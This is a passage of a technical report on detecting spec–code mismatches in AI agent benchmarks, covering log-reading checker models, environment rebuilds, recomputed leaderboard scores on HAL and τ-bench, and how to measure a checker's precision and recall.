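| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Both models agree | 29 | At least 76% | At least 88% |
| A separate human review at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |

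The models missed very few faulty tasks but flagged many sound ones. Half of the tasks were faulty, so even a checker that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%. GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. At the same error rates, fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct in a benchmark where 10% of tasks are faulty.

The recall figures may be somewhat too high because the hand check started from automated flags. In a separate test against the list from Amazon's reviewers, Sonnet flagged all 24 tasks and GPT-5 flagged 22. But the two human reviews disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, so some of the models' apparent errors reflect disagreement about what counts as a fault.

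A larger gap is that step 1 considers only failed runs, so the procedure can find false fails but not false passes. In the harvest game, the player that always asks for 30 scores 100, so the checker would stop at step 1. τ-bench itself has false passes, such as those of the agent that does nothing. Finding false passes requires searching the successful runs for any in which the agent broke a rule or skipped the task. CAISI's reviewers did roughly this when they flagged successes that differed from the intended solution.

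Step 2 can hide faults too. If the agent breaks the policy in a task that is also faulty, the checker attributes the failure to the agent and never reaches step 4. Reading runs from several agents reduces this risk, because at least one of them will probably have followed the policy.

A checker also needs the option of attributing a failure to the benchmark. Yang and colleagues had a model sort the failed runs of four agents on RUT-Bench into five types, all of them agent failures. The most common type was calling tools in the wrong order, which they attribute partly to overconfidence.

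Some of these failures are probably false fails, judging by the instructions for this sorting. The same type includes cases where the agent used an equivalent lookup tool that the grader did not accept. The instructions also note that the environment treats some tools as changing the state even though their names begin with "get" or "search", and that calling one of these too early counts as the wrong order. An agent could reasonably take a tool with such a name for a harmless lookup. A sixth type, for faults in the benchmark, would have given some idea of how many failures were false.

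### What to show the checker and what to ask for

The purpose of the review should settle most of these choices. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes defining the purpose the first step, and one purpose it lists is finding out whether the evaluation worked as intended. Kirgis and colleagues add that the purpose determines which errors matter. Someone who wants to find and repair faults can accept many false alarms if people check them, but someone estimating how common faults are has to control both false alarms and misses.

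A log alone is enough to show that a result breaks a rule, even when the code is private. The code helps explain the cause and may reveal other inputs that trigger the same fault. But it can also bias a checker that lacks the rules, as it did the test writers in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments. A cautious approach is to have the checker work out the required result from the rule before it sees the code. Adding logs to a review of files also helps. Wang and colleagues' auditor flagged major issues in more tasks when it could read recorded runs.

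Existing logs require no new runs, and any fault found in them has already affected a real run. They are a good place to start when published scores are in doubt. But capable players tend to follow the rules, and a harvest player that never requests more than 10 leaves no evidence of a fault in how the environment handles larger requests. Deliberate probing is the better choice for a new environment with few logs.

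UK AISI first had its model read entire logs, but got more reliable results by giving it one message at a time. A single message isn't enough to detect a mismatch, because the checker needs to see both the action and its effect. One complete entry from the harvest log, with the request and both totals, is enough to test the limit. Other rules span several steps, such as the rule that the game ends after ten turns. For those, a program can extract the relevant fields from the whole log, so the checker reads ten short lines instead of hundreds of messages.

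CAISI asked its checker for message numbers so that people could go straight to the relevant part of a log. Kirgis and colleagues also required their checkers to cite evidence, and between a quarter and a third of the flags were still wrong. A citation therefore doesn't make a verdict reliable, but it makes a wrong one quicker to dismiss. A program can also confirm that the quoted line exists in the log, which rules out invented quotations.

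**Showing or hiding the score.** CAISI's reviewers had trouble working out from the log whether a run had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the score. This makes sense when the question is how an agent succeeded, but if the grader is under suspicion, the score may sway the checker. Kirgis and colleagues say they did not tell their checkers a run's result when asking whether it deserved to pass, although the first step of their written procedure depends on that result. Someone testing the grader can have the checker judge the run without seeing the score, compare the judgment with the score, and have a person read each case where they disagree.

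A model that reads logs can also be wrong, so somebody has to check its instructions and its readings. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a useful reader. This is plausible, and the high recall on the airline tasks supports it. But in the same results, GPT-5 raised a false alarm on almost half of the sound tasks, so a person should confirm a flag before anyone changes the benchmark.

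## Rebuilding the environment and recomputing the scores

Rebuilding an environment and recomputing its scores each produce a separate result that a program can compare with the original, whereas a checker model that reads code or logs produces only a judgment, however often it rereads them. In a *rebuild*, another model writes a new version of the environment from its rule text alone, and a program runs both versions on the same actions. This tests whether the environment follows its rules. In a *recomputation*, someone recalculates the published scores from the lower-level records of each run, which tests the surrounding code that grades, logs and adds up the results.

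### How a rebuild works

For the harvest game, the second model would receive the rule but not the line `min(request, 10)`. If it follows the rule, the two versions agree on requests up to 10 and disagree on larger ones. A tester can compare thousands of games because they don't have to write an expected result for each action.

Both versions need the same chance events. If each one shuffles the cards with its own code, the same seed can produce different hands. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating chance as an extra player. A deal or a dice roll is then an input like any other move, so a tester can send the same deal to both versions.

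Their study, from Google DeepMind, had a different aim. A model wrote game engines that a search program used to choose its moves. The model received the rules and some sample play from the real game, and revised its code wherever it disagreed with the sample play. Someone checking a suspect environment should leave out the sample play, because it would come from the suspect code. A rebuild corrected against the faulty harvest game would trim requests too.

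A rebuilt version can be wrong even with the real game as a guide. Most of the ten engines that Lehrach and colleagues tested were accurate, but the one for gin rummy matched the real game on only 84% of the tests from the sample play and 79% of those from new play. Current models would probably do better.

A model can also fill gaps with the rules of a similar game. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a coding agent build a Pokémon card game, starting from rules on the web. An early attempt used the rules of a different card game. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that separately written programs share errors more often than chance would predict, so agreement between two versions doesn't prove that they are correct.

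### Choosing the actions

Comparing a rebuilt environment with the original reveals only the differences that the tested actions trigger. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small army game with a tiebreak that decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. Model-written code that omits the tiebreak can match the real game on every move in a random sample. A player that planned without the tiebreak won 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% when both sides planned with the correct rules.

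If a random game triggers a rule with probability *r*, the chance that none of *N* random games triggers it is (1 − *r*)^*N*. For the tiebreak, this chance is about 60% with 20 games and 8% with 100. For a rule that random play triggers once in 1,000 games, it is about 90% with 100 games.

Using better players can reveal more mismatches than adding games. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built by hand to demonstrate the problem, faulty code passed all 8,156 comparisons from 2,000 random games and then lost every match it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent planner produced four mismatches. A constructed example like this doesn't show how often such faults occur.

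Karten and colleagues used trained agents for the same purpose. A coding agent had written fast new versions of five environments, and they trained players in the old and new versions of each and tested them in both. A gap in the results would suggest that the versions differ in states that only skilled players reach. They report that all five environments passed, but one pass is doubtful. In a simulation of a running robot, players trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the old one. That 107-point difference exceeds the paper's 100-point limit for calling two versions equivalent.

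Comparing whole games also does little to locate a fault. When the coding agent got feedback only from end-to-end tests, it failed to produce a working robot simulation in 42 rounds. With additional tests of individual parts, it succeeded in five, because those tests exposed errors such as a wrong sign in one of the forces. In a Pokémon battle simulator, tests of single parts caught 68% of the bugs, tests of parts working together caught 24%, and whole-game comparisons caught the remaining 8%. The tests of single parts ran first, so their share may include bugs that the later tests would also have caught. It therefore makes sense to compare whole games to find out whether two versions differ, and then use smaller tests to find the cause.

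In a small environment, a tester can check every action in every reachable state. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compared model-written programs with a true environment for all four actions in each of 105,840 reachable states, a total of 423,360 comparisons. The harvest game has only 460 reachable combinations of turn and total, so trying every request from 0 to 100 in each would take 46,460 comparisons.

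### A rebuild tested on 50 card games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested a rebuild in detail. Their benchmark consists of 50 two-player betting games with hidden cards. Twelve language models played more than 40,000 matches of these games against one another. A procedural generator assembles each game from modules for actions such as dealing, betting and peeking at cards. Each module has its own rule text, and the generator joins these texts into a rulebook.

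A generator, rather than a language model, wrote the individual games, although the researchers used models to help develop the generator. The rules and the code come from the same modules, so they should agree more often than in a game that a model writes from scratch. The number of faults in these games is therefore a poor guide to the number in model-written environments, but the games are still a useful test of the method.

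One of the rulebooks shows why the comparison has to start from the text. If a player bets more than the maximum, the game reduces the bet to the maximum, so a line like `min(request, 10)` would be correct there. The rulebook also covers bets below the minimum, which the game replaces with a random legal amount. The harvest rule leaves that case open.

#### What reading missed

Eight LLM auditors, working independently, and the researchers first compared all 50 rulebooks with the engine, the code that runs the games. They found no faults in the engine but found problems in 34 rulebooks. In 32 of these, the text left out a detail that the engine determines, such as whether a player who wins a peek at a card sees a random one. In 12, the text deferred certain hidden costs to the end of the game, but the engine deducts the chips immediately, so the opponent can see the smaller stack.

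After the tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues added automatic checks. They replayed recorded matches, ran a program that compares the rulebooks with the engine, and had a model from another family rebuild each game from its rulebook. These checks found an engine bug that had affected about 1% of matches. The paper credits the checks as a group, so the discovery is not clear evidence that the rebuild in particular helped. It does show that running the code can reveal a fault that nine separate reviews missed.

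#### Planted changes and real games

To test the rebuild itself, the researchers deliberately changed the engine of ten games. They tried each change with both the original and the corrected rulebooks, for up to 20 cases per change.

| Change | Does it alter play? | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a legal action | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| Charge a cost one step late | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| Delay the update of the chip count that the opponent sees | Yes | 20 of 20 |
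| Discard the newest card instead of the oldest | Yes | 6 of 8 |
| Reword the text | No | None |
| Split a simultaneous step into two | No | None |

The rebuild therefore flagged 66 of the 68 harmful cases and none of the harmless ones. Both misses involved the change to the discard rule, which has an effect only when a game forces a discard from a hand of several cards. The test games may not have triggered it often enough.

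The results were much less clear on the 50 real games. The rebuild raised 82 flags, and the researchers replayed the games to resolve each one. Most flags came from errors in the rebuild. Some pointed to problems the researchers already knew about, and two revealed new faults in the wording of the rulebooks. One rulebook described a discard pile as face-up although only the player who discards a card learns what it is, and another mentioned a "top card" without defining it.

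The planted test was easier than checking an unfamiliar game, partly because the rebuild was already known to match the original engine closely. When the researchers ran the rebuild against the unchanged engine, it raised no flags in 680 episodes and reproduced all 80 recorded matches that they replayed, so almost any difference had to come from the planted change. A new rebuild will have errors of its own, and a person will have to sort them from the real faults. At fewer than two flags per game, this is a reasonable amount of work.

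The errors in the rebuild are also this study's most relevant evidence about generated environments, because a model wrote that code from a long, detailed rulebook. The paper counts flags rather than faulty rebuilds, so it doesn't give an error rate per game.

The program that compares rulebooks with the engine looks for 19 kinds of inconsistency. On the corrected rulebooks, it checked 2,927 claims more than 220,000 times without a failure. This is good evidence that the corrections worked, but it doesn't show how many faults the program would miss. Replays also reproduced 1,540 recorded matches exactly. This confirms that the records match the engine's behaviour, but not that the behaviour is right, since the faulty harvest game would also replay perfectly.

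#### What changed when models played again

The wording faults had little effect on the ranking. Both players read the same rulebook and each model played both seats, so no model started with an advantage. When Shadarevian and colleagues left out the games with each type of fault, no rating moved by more than 0.28 chips per game, compared with a gap of about 3.3 between the best and worst models. But the games with a given wording fault also share a game mechanic, so removing them can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the mechanic.

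The researchers therefore tested the wording by giving models the prompt once with the original sentence about hidden costs and once with a clearer version. The decisions did not change in any of the 12 affected games, but clarifying a sentence about auctions did change one model's bids.

They then replayed four games in full: the two with the engine bug and the two auction games where the wording seemed most likely to matter. No model moved by more than one rank, and the largest rating change was 0.13 chips. This is small compared with the whole range but larger than the 0.09 chips that separate the top four models, whose order was already uncertain.

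Finally, they reran 542 matches from the 34 games with revised rulebooks, using the same deals. The models made the same decisions 84% to 94% of the time. When the researchers sent identical prompts twice, the models repeated their answers 88% to 97% of the time, so most of the changes were probably ordinary variation. One of seven pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra, changed significantly, although the models may have changed since the tournament.

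### Recomputing scores from the records

A rebuild could not detect two other bugs in the card-game benchmark. One garbled the rulebooks in a single tournament session. The other could replace a player's legal answer with a random move before it reached the game. A rebuild that receives the same random move will agree with the engine, because the fault is in the code between the player and the game.

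Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, looked for faults in this surrounding code on two public leaderboards, HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard. HAL runs many agents and benchmarks through shared software. Its paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covers 21,730 runs and presents this software as a way to eliminate common implementation bugs. Liu used only published records, without running any agents or calling any models, and found four errors, all of which produced believable numbers.

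#### Costs that count some calls twice

HAL publishes the cost of each run. Its logging library records many model calls twice, once for a wrapper function and once for the provider's client inside it. Both records contain the same response and token count. The cost script adds up every record, so it counts these calls twice.

Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct token count and 46 had the correct one. HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, while the recomputed cost is $74.99. Nobody could tell from the page which was right. The doubling depended on the agent and the model provider, so it changed which agents looked like good value. Comparisons between agents would still have been valid if every cost had doubled.

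#### An agent that often went ungraded

The airline tasks come from τ-bench, which grades a conversation once the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose agent, the Generalist, finishes its work, sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so grading doesn't start and HAL stores a score of zero.

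Both designs are reasonable, but together they meant that the grader ran on only 51% of the Generalist's episodes, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, an agent written for this benchmark.

Liu replayed the ungraded episodes and applied the benchmark's rule. On the 41 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. This moved it from 13 points behind Tool-Calling to a tie over the nine models overall. It still trailed for seven of the nine, down from eight, so the correction changed the size of the gaps more than their direction.

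Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged, the same weakness that benefits an idle agent. Tool-Calling had already benefited from this weakness, so the new comparison is fairer, but part of the 43% requires no skill. On tasks that do require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passed episodes on these tasks contained the required change.

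Recomputing a score also does not fix faults in the grading rule. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. In the harvest game, adding up the granted units again would catch a grader that had added up requests instead, but not the trimmed requests, because the log correctly lists 10 units as granted.

#### Logs that include the grader's actions

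The τ-bench grader finds the correct final state of the database by replaying the reference solution in the environment that the agent used. The environment adds every action to a list, including the replayed ones, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions.

Liu found actions by the grader in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete reference solution. A checker model given such a record would probably mark everything the agent did as correct.

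These actions are hard to remove because they don't always come last. They usually do, but when the Generalist transfers a customer to a human, its closing message follows them. In the first audit, Liu looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record and so wrongly classed 73 Generalist episodes as ungraded, an error corrected in a later publication. This was a silent mismatch in the recomputation itself, which therefore also needs checking against known results. In the corrected version, rerunning the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored score for all 1,951 graded records.

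#### New grading code and old logs

τ²-bench has a command that scores old logs with newer grading code. In some of its telecom runs, the agent works alone, without a simulated customer. The command recognises these runs by the name of one agent, but four files came from a closely related agent with another name. It therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer-side tools that the runs had used, and every replayed call to those tools failed.

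The command printed warnings but continued, because a lenient replay keeps old logs usable after tools change. It then returned scores 59 to 82 points lower than the originals, in one case 17% instead of 99%. A file from the agent the command recognises kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drop.

Regrading can change a ranking even when it is done correctly. An update to the banking tasks fixed several grading faults and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The update's release notes warned that old and new scores were not comparable. Another update changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without such a warning. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 results changed, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail.

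### What this implies for generated benchmarks

Both leaderboards are established and actively maintained, and the study was not designed to examine model-written code. It gives no fault rate for generated benchmarks and doesn't show whether models make such errors more or less often than people do. Two leaderboards are also too few to show how common the errors are elsewhere. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because the same conditions are widespread, which is plausible, but the study didn't measure this.

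The conditions apply to generated code because a generated benchmark also needs an environment, a grader and a log, and separate model calls often write them. Each part can pass its own tests while the combination fails. Suppose the harvest grader replays the reference player in the same game object to confirm that 100 units are achievable. The log would then contain ten extra requests that the tested player never made. A rebuild from the harvest rule would miss this fault because the rule doesn't cover logging.

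Repair loops may even increase the risk of lenient handling, because a model that suppresses a crash without fixing its cause can leave the program running from the wrong state, as the τ²-bench command did.

### Disclosure and safeguards

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. By 7 October, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. They now describe the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound and tell users to remove the reference actions from the logs, but as of 3 November the published scores, costs and logs had not changed. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied, although a contributor had proposed a fix for the telecom problem.

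The proposed safeguards are inexpensive, and most use information that the software already has:

| Error | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Ungraded episodes | Publish the share of episodes graded next to each score |
| Doubled costs | Add up only the outermost record of each call, and publish the ratio of the total over all records to this one |
| Grader's actions in the log | Label each action with its source, and replay the reference solution in a separate environment |
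| Faulty regrading | Publish the grader version with each score and list every result that changes, and stop if too many replayed calls fail |

A note that the grader received only 51% of the episodes would greatly change how readers interpret an accuracy of 30%. Liu also recommends putting a list of known errors inside each archive of logs, because a notice on a website doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the files.

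Each of these safeguards targets an error that someone has already found. A more general check is to replay the agent's own actions from every saved run and compare the result with the stored score. In Liu's data, the replayed and stored scores matched for 97% of the graded Tool-Calling records but only 84% of the graded Generalist records. In nearly all of the Generalist mismatches, the original grader had passed the episode and the replay failed it, so the recomputed 43% may still be too low. A team building a new benchmark can run this check on its first trial games, when it can still correct the code and repeat the runs before publishing scores.

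## Measuring how many mismatches a checker finds

Every method described so far misses some mismatches and flags some correct code. The rates vary so much between benchmarks that a team should measure its checker on its own benchmark before relying on it. The team can plant known mismatches, collect faults that others have already found, and have people review a random sample of tasks.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

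When results are counted by task, recall is the share of faulty tasks that the checker flags, and precision is the share of flagged tasks that are faulty. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound tasks that the checker flags.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 100 of them faulty, and the checker has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The checker flags 80 faulty tasks and 45 of the 900 sound ones. The table compares this with a benchmark that has only 20 faulty tasks.

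| | 100 faulty tasks | 20 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Sound tasks flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Total flags | 125 | 65 |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |
| Faulty tasks missed | 20 | 4 |

If *p* is the share of faulty tasks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Precision therefore falls as a benchmark gets cleaner, even though the checker hasn't changed. If a team repairs the 80 flagged tasks in the first benchmark and runs the checker again, precision will probably be well below 25%, because the checker has already missed the 20 remaining faults once.

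Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for these measures. On the first benchmark, a checker that never flags anything is 90% accurate, which is higher than the 78.72% accuracy of SWE-Universe's quality judge.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate all three rates for a model judge. In this benchmark, models translate programming-contest problems from English into formal specifications, which define the valid inputs and the correct outputs. The researchers made these specifications executable and ran each on an average of about 230 test cases. Many of the cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had written to break one another's programs. The researchers then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 527 specifications it had written.

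| | Tests exposed a fault | Tests exposed no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Judge called it incorrect | 142 | 26 |
| Judge called it correct | 49 | 310 |

The judge missed 49 of the 191 faulty specifications, so its recall was 74.3%. Its false-alarm rate was 7.7% and its precision was 84.5%. Precision depends on how common faults are, and more than a third of the specifications in this test were faulty. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be about 52% on a benchmark where 10% of tasks are faulty.

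The judge was reviewing its own model's work, so it may have repeated some of the original misreadings. Some of its 26 false alarms may be real faults that no test triggered. The labels depend heavily on including tests that a correct specification must reject. With only the tests it must accept, 77% of this model's specifications passed, compared with 58% on the full set. One faulty specification, for a problem about pairing numbers with no common factor, checked only that they were not both even. It accepted every correct pairing but also accepted 3 and 6.

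### Planting mismatches

A planted test starts with an environment that people have already checked carefully. Someone makes one change to a copy, and the checker reads both versions. Some of the changes should be harmless rewrites, because a checker that flags every change would otherwise appear to have perfect recall. The harvest game could use these:

| Change to the correct version | Should the checker flag it? |
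|---|---|
| Replace the rule's line with `min(request, 10)` | Yes |
| Refuse requests of exactly 10 | Yes |
| Leave the limit out of the player's instructions | Yes |
| Add five bonus units on the last turn, without mentioning them | Yes |
| Make the grader add up requests | Yes |
| Write the line as `0 if request > 10 else request` | No |
| Rename a variable | No |

Before using a planted fault, the tester should find an input for which the changed version breaks the rule. Otherwise a checker could lose marks for correctly ignoring a change that has no effect.

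The set also needs variety. Shadarevian and colleagues' rebuild of card games caught 66 of 68 harmful cases, but those cases came from only four kinds of change, so they don't show how well it would catch other kinds. Omissions deserve particular attention because every system had trouble with them in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers. Seven of the errors were missed by every system.

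Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, found a related pattern in mismatches between scientific papers and their code, where the paper serves as the specification and people wrote most of the code. Models were best at noticing when a step in the paper was missing from the code, and worst at noticing when the code had an important step that the paper never mentions, like the bonus units above. A reader can check each statement in a paper against the code, but code always contains many details that a paper has good reason to omit.

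**A flag on a planted error should count as a detection only if the checker passed the original version.** *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studies a system that answers questions by writing database queries and withholds low-confidence answers. The researchers planted 480 errors in correct answers, and the system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers whose errors a model judge was supposed to catch. But it had already withheld more than a third of those same answers before they were changed.

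The same study shows why the tester should score the checker's final decision. The judge detected 58 planted errors in which the query calculated the wrong total or average, but 11 of those answers still passed because the system averaged the judge's verdict with other scores.

**Detection needs a strict definition.** A vague complaint about "limit handling" shouldn't count as finding the harvest fault. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), the researchers planted errors in the specification and had an agent build the model from it. They counted an error as detected only if the agent identified it as a defect in its log, named the affected relation and proposed a correction. They also edited any nearby text that would have revealed the error.

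**A team can test its planted mismatches by running the checker without the specification.** A mismatch is a disagreement between the specification and the code, so a checker that sees only the code should rarely find it. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper that served as the specification, the best models' average recall fell by 48% on real mismatches but by only 31% on planted ones. Models could still find some real mismatches because they remembered the paper or found a summary of it among the code files. The smaller drop on planted mismatches suggests that some of them looked odd even without the paper. The team can replace any planted mismatch that its checker finds from the code alone.

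Evaluators should read the flags that don't match a planted error, because some may identify real faults. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts and counted all other findings as false positives, even those that correctly identified existing faults. This makes precision look too low, while planting many faults in a small set raises it. It is better to take recall and the false-alarm rate from a planted test, then use the formula above to calculate precision for a realistic share of faulty tasks.

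The checker should have the same tools during testing that it will have in use. OpenAI found that precision and recall improved when its trained code reviewer could search the whole repository and run code.

### Actions that change several things at once

A checker that reads logs has to work out what state an action should have produced. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven models can do this, using model-written environments from Song and colleagues' pipeline. Each model received the current state, a tool call and the tool's source code, and predicted the new state and the message the tool would return. The researchers ran the code to get the right answers.

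The models predicted the state correctly at least 97% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for actions with a single change, and no model exceeded 4% for actions with five changes.

These scores understate how well the models would do as log checkers. The models had to predict the whole state exactly, whereas a log contains the actual new state, so a checker only has to notice what is wrong. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved a timestamp or generated identifier that nobody could predict without running the code. Even if all of these counted as successes, GPT-5.4 would have been right on only about 42% of the samples with three or more changes. Letting the models reason first made little difference for most of them.

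The types of error are still informative for anyone designing a planted test:

- *Missing side effects.* When an action with three or more changes should have created a new record and the prediction failed, the models left the record out in 68% to 79% of cases. A checker with the same weakness could overlook an environment that forgets to create one.
- *Right message, wrong state.* In at least half of the failures with three or more changes, four of the models predicted the message correctly. Planted faults should therefore include some where the message is right and one stored field is wrong.
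- *Invented rules.* One call added three wildlife observations, which the code accepted. Three models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although values such as 38.75 are perfectly ordinary. Another rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of one another, although they were more than 11 days apart. A checker that invents rules in this way will raise false alarms on correct code.

Some of the groups were very small, so the exact figures for actions with many changes are uncertain.

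### How far planted results carry over

Checkers usually do better on planted faults than on natural ones. SCICOQA contains 543 mismatches that GPT-5 planted and 92 real ones from reproducibility reports and complaints on GitHub. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted mismatches, where it had the advantage of having written them, but none of the 22 models found more than 46.7% of the real ones. In the text-to-SQL study, the system withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that its model had produced naturally, compared with 70% to 90% for planted errors.

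Part of the gap in SCICOQA comes from the mix of faults. Direct contradictions between paper and code made up 78% of the planted set but only 55% of the real one, which contained more steps that the paper never mentions. A team can partly correct for this by reporting recall separately for each type of fault. Suppose a checker finds 90% of contradictions and 40% of unmentioned steps. Its overall recall is 65% on a test with equal numbers of each, but only 50% if four-fifths of the natural faults are unmentioned steps. Nobody knows the natural mix in advance, although the hand reviews described below give some idea of it.

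Planted tests are more reliable for choosing between checkers. Across the 22 models, recall on planted mismatches had a correlation of 0.94 with recall on real ones.

Whether a person or a model introduced a fault also matters. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that test suites designed around model-written code missed bugs in human-written programs far more often than bugs in model-written ones. Natural faults in a generated benchmark come from a model, so hand-made faults may be unrepresentative. A team could save the faulty versions that its own pipeline produces and use them as test cases, since these are natural faults and take no extra work to create.

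Any measured recall also goes out of date quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents CRED, a benchmark that tests how well models find errors in economics papers about the effects of policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, roughly a year later, the best models found about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell about 90-fold within a year.

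Recall on a generated environment is likely to be below 99%, because that figure comes from papers with a single error each, and recall fell when a paper contained several. Raw generated environments often have many faults, such as the 12.4 defects per website reported earlier, so a test with planted faults should include some environments with several at once. The precision results in CRED come from an older model, so they don't show how many false alarms accompany the 99% recall. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip.

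Even so, the trend is strong enough that older results, including those from SCICOQA and Verus-SpecGym, probably understate what the best current models can do. It makes sense to keep the planted set private and rerun it whenever the checker's model changes. Once every candidate scores close to 100%, the set needs harder faults.

### Using faults that other people found

Faults that maintainers have already fixed arose naturally, so using them avoids the main weakness of a planted test. The tester runs the checker on the version before each fix and counts how many of the faults it reports. Wang and colleagues' audit system found two-thirds of such faults in Terminal-Bench 2. Outside that benchmark, people fully agreed with 73% of its major findings.

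The faults should be ones that the maintainers found without help from the checker or a similar model. Recent fixes are better than old ones, because a model may have seen an old fix in training. Most of the models in SCICOQA did worst on the most recent papers. The collection will over-represent faults that people notice and report. People complain about impossible tasks, but players have little reason to report a fault like the harvest line, which gives them points they haven't earned.

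Someone also has to check the reference answers. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, had a model write formal specifications for 188 problems and compared them with human-curated references. The two were equivalent in 150 cases. Of the 38 disagreements, 16 came from faults in the references, 17 were acceptable variations or different readings of an ambiguous problem, and only five came from errors in the model's specifications. Counting every disagreement as a model error would have given an error rate of 20%, when the true rate was under 3%.

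In the same study, a second type of check caught seven faulty specifications that a model judge had passed. The check was *property-based testing*, in which a program generates many values in search of one that breaks a stated property. For each example, the program checked that the specification accepted the input, accepted the expected output, and rejected every other output it tried. This last check exposes specifications that are too loose, such as a harvest rule that requires only that nobody receive more than 10 units.

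Property-based testing caught two of the seven errors. The other five specifications were all too strict. Three of them wrongly restricted the output in unusual cases that none of the examples reached, so the tests missed these errors. With only seven errors, the result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 4% to 71%. The tests were much faster than checking equivalence with a theorem-proving model, however. They took nine minutes to find 13 faults in the human-written references for the same problems, while the equivalence check took about eight hours.

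### Reviewing flagged and unflagged tasks

People can measure precision directly by reading the flags. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), the researchers reviewed all 316 flags that their checker raised in 60 published AI papers. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors across 15 versions of five papers that team members had co-written. This combination is practical, but it doesn't count the natural errors that the checker missed. To find those, people have to read some of the tasks that it didn't flag.

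In the benchmark with 100 faulty tasks, the checker left 875 tasks unflagged, 20 of them faulty. A random sample of 100 unflagged tasks would contain about two faulty ones. Finding two would put the fault rate among unflagged tasks between 0.2% and 7%, or between 2 and 62 missed faulty tasks, so the checker's recall could be anywhere from 56% to 97%. A sample of this size is enough to identify a very poor checker, but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one.

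Mixing flagged and unflagged tasks and hiding the checker's verdicts helps, because reviewers may read a task less carefully if they know it has passed. The sample can also reveal types of fault that the checker often misses. On one coding benchmark, people reported tests with too little coverage in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's agent pipeline.

Another option is to combine the findings of several checkers. For 20 of their papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the findings of three models by hand and added the correct ones to their list of known mismatches, which brought the total to 129. Against this list, GPT-5 had 88% precision and 51% recall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 95% precision and 41% recall. The true recall is probably lower, since the list leaves out any mismatch that every model and every person missed.

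### What a clean hand check proves

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents gg-bench, a benchmark of two-player games for which OpenAI's o1 wrote both the rules and the code. The model wrote 1,000 games, and 126 remained after automatic filters removed those that crashed, went on too long or had no clearly beatable opponent. The researchers then picked ten of the 126 at random, read the code, played the games and found that all ten matched their rules.

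If a share *p* of the games is faulty, the chance that ten random games are all sound is about (1 − *p*)^10, which is 5% for *p* = 26%. The clean sample therefore rules out fault rates above roughly 26% at 95% confidence. Adjusted for the sample coming from only 126 games, the limit is 31 faulty games. The table gives the limit for larger samples, without this adjustment.

| Tasks checked, all sound | Highest fault rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
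|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For samples of about 30 or more, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer.

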